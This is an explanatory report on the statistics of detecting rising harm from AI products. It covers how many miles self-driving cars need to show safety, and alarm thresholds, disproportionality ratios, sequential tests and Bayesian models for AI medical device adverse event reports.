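American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than that.

Suppose the cars' true rate is exactly 1.09 per 100 million miles. The expected number of deaths in *n* million miles is then 0.0109*n*, and the Poisson probability of no deaths at all is e^(−0.0109*n*). A record without deaths is convincing only if it would be unlikely at this rate, and 95% confidence means setting the probability at 5%:

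e^(−0.0109*n*) = 0.05

*n* = −ln(0.05) ÷ 0.0109 = 2.996 ÷ 0.0109 ≈ 275 million miles

This is about three times the average distance between deaths. If one person died, the cars would need to drive 435 million miles to show the same thing, and if two died, 578 million.

NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, which lowers the requirement slightly to 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts the rate for the first quarter of 2026 at 0.99. That rate would raise the requirement to 303 million miles, but the first quarter tends to have a lower rate than the rest of the year.

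The choice of benchmark matters more than these updates. The blog Driverless Future argued in 2016 that the calculation should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people, and arrived at 291 million miles. Human drivers in the cities that IIHS studied had 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. With that rate as the benchmark, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough.

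*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from an exact formula. Kalra and Paddock used the normal distribution for a separate estimate, that the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to measure their fatality rate to within 20%. About 96 people would die over that distance, which is enough deaths for the approximation to work well.

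A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, a distance that seemed out of reach in 2016. Waymo's cars had covered 220.6 million miles by March 2026, so distance is now less of an obstacle. But Waymo keeps changing its software, and miles driven on an old version are weaker evidence about a new one. At Waymo's average pace between the end of 2024 and March 2026, about 11 million miles a month, a single version would need about two years to cover 275 million miles by itself, and it would have to do so without a death.

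Detecting that a fleet has become more dangerous takes longer still. Suppose its fatality rate doubled from 1.09 to 2.18 per 100 million miles. Analysts would need about 850 million miles of driving to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. About 18 people would die over that distance, compared with nine at the old rate.

Less severe crashes give much faster warning. At Waymo's published rate of 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, its cars would be in about eight a month. If that rate doubled, there would be a 73% chance of at least 14 in a single month, compared with 3% at the old rate. This works only if the fault that kills people also causes milder injuries and somebody publishes the mileage.

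### A device with 20 reports a year

Suppose an AI device normally generates 20 reports a year. If its harm rate rises by 50% and nothing else changes, the expected number rises to 30.

An analyst first has to choose the number of reports that will trigger an alarm. If reports average 20 a year, the chance of 28 or more in a year is 5.3%, and the chance of 29 or more is 3.4%. The threshold therefore has to be 29 to keep the risk of a false alarm below 5%. If the average rises to 30, the chance of reaching 29 is 60%, so in two years out of five the system would miss a 50% rise in harm.

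For products with fewer reports, the rise has to be much larger. The table shows how large it must be for an 80% chance of an alarm within one year:

| Normal reports per year | Reports needed for an alarm | Harm rate must rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4.0 times the old rate |
| 5 | 10 | 2.5 times |
| 20 | 29 | 1.7 times |
| 100 | 118 | 1.3 times |

Most AI devices have fewer reports than the first row. Ren and colleagues found no matching report or European notice for 826 of 903 devices during their entire time on sale.

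These figures also assume that analysts know the normal rate. If they have only last year's count of 20 reports, which may have been unusually low or high, they would need at least 33 reports this year to be equally confident of a rise. The chance of getting that many after a 50% rise in the rate is only 32%.

The Poisson distribution also assumes that reports arrive independently, but late and bulk filing violate that assumption. If batches doubled the variance of the yearly count, the threshold of 29 would give a false alarm in about 9% of years instead of 3.4%. Raising the threshold would bring the false alarm rate back down but make real rises harder to detect.

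### What hides a rise and what imitates one

The next table keeps the same device and changes one thing at a time:

| What happens | Expected reports | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 20 | 3% |
| Harm rate rises 50% | 30 | 60% |
| Harm rate rises 50%, but the reporting fraction falls by a third | 20 | 3% |
| Harm rate rises 50%, but reports arrive six months late | 25 | 24% |
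| Harm rate rises 50%, but only a quarter of reports can be tied to AI | 7.5, up from 5 | 22% |
| Harm rate rises 50% and use doubles | 60 | Over 99% |
| Harm rate stays the same, but use doubles | 40 | 97% |
| Harm rate stays the same, but publicity raises the reporting fraction by half | 30 | 60% |

If the harm rate rises by half while the fraction of harms reported falls by a third, the rate of reports stays the same, because 1.5 × ⅔ = 1. Analysts would not detect the rise, even if they waited longer. The reporting fraction could fall without any misconduct, for example if clinicians stopped reporting a familiar problem.

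A constant reporting delay of six months only postpones detection. In the first year after the harm rate rises, reports received in the first six months still describe events from before the rise, so the expected total for the year is 10 + 15 = 25. All the reports received in the second year describe events from after the rise.

In the attribution row, analysts count only the reports they can tie to the AI, which lowers the threshold to 10. Handley and colleagues judged a quarter of the reports they examined potentially related to AI. If the AI is responsible for only that share of a device's reports and only its errors become more frequent, counting every report about the device doesn't help. The total would rise from 20 to 22.5, and the chance of an alarm would be 11%.

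Doubled use is the change most easily mistaken for a rise in the harm rate. It would set off the alarm 97% of the time, even though each patient was as safe as before. If analysts knew that use had doubled, they would expect 40 reports and could raise the threshold to 52. They would then have an 86% chance of detecting a real 50% rise in the harm rate, which is better than before because a larger number of reports makes the comparison more precise. Publicity is harder to correct for because analysts can't look up what fraction of harms are reported.

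### Comparing one product's reports with another's

Disproportionality analysis is meant to work around missing data on how much a product is used. It compares the share of one product's reports that describe a particular problem with the same share for other products. Regulators have long used it for drugs.

Kelly, Stanford and colleagues (2026), in *Signal detection of adverse events in medical devices using natural language processing*, tested it on Australian reports about pelvic mesh, an implant that caused some women severe chronic pain. The device contained no AI, but the data show how the method works. By the end of 2017 the database held these reports:

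| | Pain | Other problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pelvic mesh | 77 | 25 | 102 |
| Hernia mesh | 8 | 38 | 46 |

Pain appears in 77 of 102 reports on pelvic mesh (75%) and in 8 of 46 on hernia mesh (17%). The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the first share divided by the second, or 0.755 ÷ 0.174 = 4.3. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) divides the ratio of pain reports to other reports for pelvic mesh by the same ratio for hernia mesh, which gives (77 ÷ 25) ÷ (8 ÷ 38) = 14.6. Both would be 1 if pain made up the same share of reports for both products.

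The ratio also has to be larger than chance would explain. *Pharmacovigilance profiles of three generations of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists*, a study of heart and blood-pressure drugs, counts a PRR as a signal if it is at least 2, is based on at least three relevant reports, and has a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce, and for the mesh table it is about 44. The study also used two Bayesian measures, which pull ratios based on few reports toward 1, and accepted a signal only if all four of its methods agreed.

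Unlike a simple count, disproportionality doesn't rise just because more people use a product. If twice as many women had received pelvic mesh, the table might have shown 154 pain reports and 50 others, and the PRR would still be 4.3. A fall in the reporting fraction also leaves the PRR unchanged if it affects all problems equally. But for the same reason, the method can't detect that a product has become more dangerous if all its harms rise in the same proportion. It also can't give the risk to a patient without figures on use, as *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines* points out.

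The method assumes that the other products have a normal mix of reports, but which products to include is partly a matter of choice. In Kelly and colleagues' data, adding other kinds of mesh to the comparison group raises the share of its reports that involve pain from 17% to 35% and lowers the PRR from 4.3 to 2.2.

For AI devices the comparison would be much worse, because the bioMérieux instrument and the Dario meter account for 594 of the 943 reports in Babic and colleagues' data. Suppose that 80% of those 594 reports and 10% of the other 349 concern wrong results. Suppose also that another AI device has 20 reports, 10 of them about wrong results. Compared with all 943 reports, that device's PRR is 0.9, which suggests no problem. Leaving out the two dominant products raises its PRR to 5.

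Statisticians call this masking. It was a concern in *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* because one drug supplied 51% of the reports in the comparison group. According to the paper, serious masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects rarely reported events. Comparing an AI device with everything in MAUDE would therefore reduce masking, but the comparison group for software that reads scans would then include hip implants and infusion pumps.

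A new kind of failure is also hard to test for, because the calculation divides by zero if no comparison product has ever had the problem. Kelly and colleagues started testing only once every cell in the table held at least one report. *Signal Detection Using Change Point Analysis to Identify Safety Signals* (Takahashi, Yokoi and colleagues, 2026) lists such empty cells and frequent design changes among the reasons why methods designed for drugs may not suit devices. Unlike reports about a drug, whose molecule stays the same, reports about an AI device may cover several versions of its software, and those about older versions make a fault in the newest one harder to detect.

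### Testing after every report

Checking the harm rate every month instead of once a year may reveal a rise months earlier, but it will also produce more false alarms. Even a yearly test with a 3.4% false-alarm rate has a 29% chance of at least one false alarm over ten years. Sequential tests are designed to allow repeated checks.

The best known is the sequential probability ratio test. For the device with 20 reports a year, it works like this:

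1. Choose two rates to compare, such as the old rate of 20 a year and a suspected new rate of 30.
2. At every check, calculate how many times more likely the reports so far would be at the new rate than at the old one. This likelihood ratio is 1.5^*x* × e^(−0.5*m*), where *x* is the number of reports received and *m* is the number expected at the old rate.
3. Raise the alarm if the ratio reaches 20.

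Each report multiplies the ratio by 1.5, and time without reports reduces it. If the old rate still holds, the chance that the ratio will *ever* reach 20 is at most one in 20, however often the analyst checks it. But the alarm requires more reports than a single test at a fixed date would, 33 instead of 29 after one year and 57 instead of 52 after two. *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) likewise notes that the test usually has less power than the best single test at a fixed date.

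The alarm comes after about a year and a half on average if the true rate has risen to 30, and after about six months if it has doubled to 40. The chance of an early alarm is probably worth the higher threshold for the people harmed in the meantime.

Newer versions remove some of the choices. The maximized test, maxSPRT, uses whichever higher rate best fits the data, so the analyst doesn't have to guess 30 in advance. It can raise an alarm after a single report if that report comes early enough. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (2015) describes this as inappropriate for products already on sale and provides exact thresholds for tests that require more events. The method in *Bayesian sequential analysis of adverse events with binary data* (2025) also evaluates the evidence across all the higher rates, and it doesn't require a schedule for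 dividing the permitted 5% risk of a false alarm among successive checks.

A regulator would also have to watch many products at once. *Sequential FDR and pFDR control under arbitrary dependence* (2024) adapts sequential testing to this task by limiting the expected share of alarms that are false. In a test on a drug database, the method flagged several drugs for unusually frequent reports of amnesia. Earlier medical studies had already linked some of these drugs to memory loss.

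All these tests require a baseline for what happens when nothing is wrong. In the simple version, the baseline is the normal number of reports, which depends on use and on the reporting fraction, and neither is available for most AI devices. The baseline should also change whenever the software does. Suppose a manufacturer releases an update every three months, and one version raises the harm rate by 50% until the next version corrects it. Over those three months, the expected number of reports rises from 5 to 7.5, and even a test limited to exactly that period has only a 22% chance of detecting the increase.

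*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) applies sequential tests to a different problem, harm concentrated in one group of patients. It compares a group's share of reports with its share of patients. If women are 40% of the patients but 70% of those in the reports, the ratio is 1.75. This could mean that women are harmed more or only that they report more. If the number of reports per actual harm is at most 1.25 times as high for women as for patients overall, women's true risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

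On data about vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, the method found groups already known to be worse off, using only a fraction of the available reports. It would lack some of the data it needs for AI devices, because nobody publishes which patients the software is used on, and the public reports often omit the personal details needed to assign a patient to a group.

A hospital can run such tests on the software's own data, without using the report database. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes methods that raise an alarm when incoming data no longer resemble earlier data, and one that responds only to changes that worsen performance. The latter is more useful because a hospital's patients can change without the software becoming less accurate.

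### Bayesian surveillance and machine reading

When a product has few reports, it makes sense to combine its record with what analysts already know about similar products. In the simplest Bayesian model, analysts guess the rate and decide how much data the guess should count as. If they guess 20 reports a year, count that guess as one year of data and then receive 30 reports over the next year, the new estimate is (20 + 30) ÷ 2 = 25. The estimate for a new product stays close to the guess, but the guess matters less as the product's record grows.

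*Federated Bayesian Surveillance of Mechanical Thrombectomy Adverse Events* (Rijhwani, 2026) applied this kind of model to 8,617 MAUDE reports on catheters that remove blood clots. It treated each manufacturer's reports as a separate site that shared only summary counts. Without random noise added to protect patients' privacy, the model predicted held-out reports slightly better than one that pooled all the reports, probably because the manufacturers' devices fail in different ways. Adding the noise made the predictions much worse.

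The comparison with other methods that share data between sites means little, because Rijhwani had not tuned them and they never moved from their starting values. The model also doesn't measure how dangerous the catheters are, because Rijhwani had to measure exposure by the number of years with reports instead of the number of procedures. Rijhwani didn't try to detect a rise over time, and had six times as many reports on one type of catheter as Reuters found for all AI devices combined.

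Rijhwani sorted the reports with keyword rules, and 25% of them matched no category. Keyword rules can also misclassify reports. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a study of heart catheters, states that its rules could not recognize denials, so a narrative saying that the patient had no stroke might count as a stroke.

*MADE* (Agarwal, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 language models on assigning problem codes to FDA device reports from a list of 1,154. It scored them from 0 to 1, with credit for finding correct codes, a penalty for adding wrong ones, and equal weight for every code. The best overall score was 0.54, reached by both OpenAI's GPT-5 and a small model trained on past reports. The small model scored 0.74 on the most common codes but 0.12 on the rarest, where GPT-5 had the best score, 0.34.

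The rare codes matter most for early warning, because a new kind of failure is rare at first. The confidence ratings from two of the models were also almost useless for picking out the errors. Agarwal and colleagues advise against using the system for regulatory work.

Models have improved since GPT-5, so these scores probably understate what current models can do. But nobody has checked how consistently the FDA's own staff assign the codes, and a better model might lose points for disagreeing with a carelessly assigned code.

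Machine reading works better on a narrow question. Kelly and colleagues used a method that groups words into topics to decide only whether a report was about pain. It identified all 70 pelvic mesh reports that clinicians had classified as pain, and wrongly classified 7 of the other 32 as pain. They then simulated such errors 1,000 times, and every simulation still produced a signal, though sometimes in a different quarter. When they shuffled the mesh types so that there was no real difference between them, the three detection methods they tested gave false alarms in less than 5% of cases.

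Researchers might ask a model an equally narrow question about AI devices, such as whether a report describes a wrong output. That could save them much of the reading that Ong and colleagues had to do by hand. It would not help with the 35% of reports in which Handley and colleagues found too little information to judge the AI's role.

### One sudden failure and many small ones

A distinctive failure can be detected from very few reports. Suppose a device starts failing in a way that would normally be reported about once in ten years. The chance of two such reports in a given year by coincidence is about 0.5%, so the second report is good grounds for an investigation. If the fault now produces five reports a year, the second will arrive after about five months on average.

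Such a failure is also easier to attribute. For example, four crashes in glare, dust or fog led NHTSA to focus on how FSD handles poor visibility, and in another case several Teslas ran red lights at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland.

A small rise across many products is far harder to detect. Suppose ten AI devices each produce two reports a year, and harm from all of them rises by 50%. Each device would need six reports to set off an alarm, and would have an 8% chance of reaching that number. If the reports were combined, the total would rise from 20 to 30, with a 60% chance of setting off an alarm. But someone would have to think of combining them, perhaps because the devices all rely on the same underlying model, and MAUDE has no field that would show this.

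A rise in missed diagnoses is even harder to detect, because hardly any of them produce a report. In the MASAI trial's group without AI, 1.76 women per 1,000 had a cancer diagnosed between screening rounds. A study would need about 940,000 women in each group, nearly 18 times as many as MASAI had, for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise in that rate. Only linked health records from a large population could supply enough patients, and the software would probably have changed by the time the missed cancers became apparent.

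A 10% rise in the harm rate could still harm more people than a sudden failure. If software that reads 10 million scans a year goes from missing 17,600 cancers a year to missing 19,360, it misses 1,760 more, and no single case would look different from an ordinary miss.

### Do present systems give early enough warning?

Passive surveillance has a good record with drugs. *A stratification method based on clustering* cites a review of 228 US drug safety communications. The concern first came from the FDA's adverse event reports in 87 of them (38%) and from clinical trials in 36%. According to *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions*, disproportionality methods can detect signals years earlier than manual review, but people then have to check large numbers of signals.

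NHTSA similarly argues that its crash reports only have to show the agency where to look. It doesn't say how long after the first relevant crash its investigations began, but the Avride case suggests that the process can be quick, because a recall followed about 15 weeks after the agency opened an investigation based on 16 mild crashes.

Two recent studies of medical devices also seem to support the optimistic view. In the Australian data, reports of pain with pelvic mesh became disproportionately common in the second half of 2014, about three years before the regulator withdrew mesh for pelvic organ prolapse in November 2017. In Japan, Takahashi and colleagues examined reports of endoleaks, in which blood leaks around a stent graft meant to seal off a weakened artery. The average rose from 39 to 84 reports a month in April 2015, more than two years before the regulator's alert of July 2017.

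Both results are less encouraging than they look. Kelly and colleagues already knew that pelvic mesh had caused pain, whereas a regulator in 2014 would have had to search all devices for all problems. The signal also came 16 years after the first pelvic mesh went on sale in Australia and eight years after the first adverse event report. The regulator had reviewed the product in 2008 and judged the reported complication rate low, though it recognized that many events probably went unreported.

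Takahashi and colleagues dated the change to April 2015 by adding up how far each month's count was above or below the average for the whole period. That average includes data up to 2022, so nobody could have done the calculation in 2015. They repeated the test using only the data available at each date. Confidence in a change first exceeded 90% more than briefly in April 2016, and stayed above 90% from September. With quarterly instead of monthly counts, confidence did not reach 90% until early 2018, after the alert. The researchers warn against concluding that the method would have detected the problem before the regulator did, because the regulator may have noticed it long before publishing anything. They also had no figures on how many grafts surgeons were implanting.

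Present systems have sometimes failed because reports never arrived, and statistical methods can't detect a rise in harm from reports that weren't filed. Philips linked only 30 reports to its foam in the decade before its recall, and Ford learned of one fatal BlueCruise crash from an owners' forum. Ren and colleagues found no earlier public record for about half of the recalled AI devices in their data.

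In the other kind of case, there were enough reports to raise an alarm, but the warning didn't lead to a timely answer. After TruDi gained its AI feature, reports came in fast enough to pass an alarm threshold of seven within about four months, but it was still disputed years later whether the AI was at fault. Tesla's crash count has also risen by far more than chance can explain, but nobody can interpret the rise without mileage data.

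The documented successes mostly involve failures that a person could recognize from a few reports, such as Avride's cars hitting objects in their lane. There is a fairly strong case that present systems give adequate warning of such failures, provided the company hears about the events and reports them honestly. The calculations suggest that detecting a moderate rise in a familiar kind of harm would take a year or more, even with 20 reports a year and a known baseline. Most AI devices have neither that many reports nor a known baseline. None of the documented cases involves a small rise spread over many products, which would be the hardest kind to detect early.
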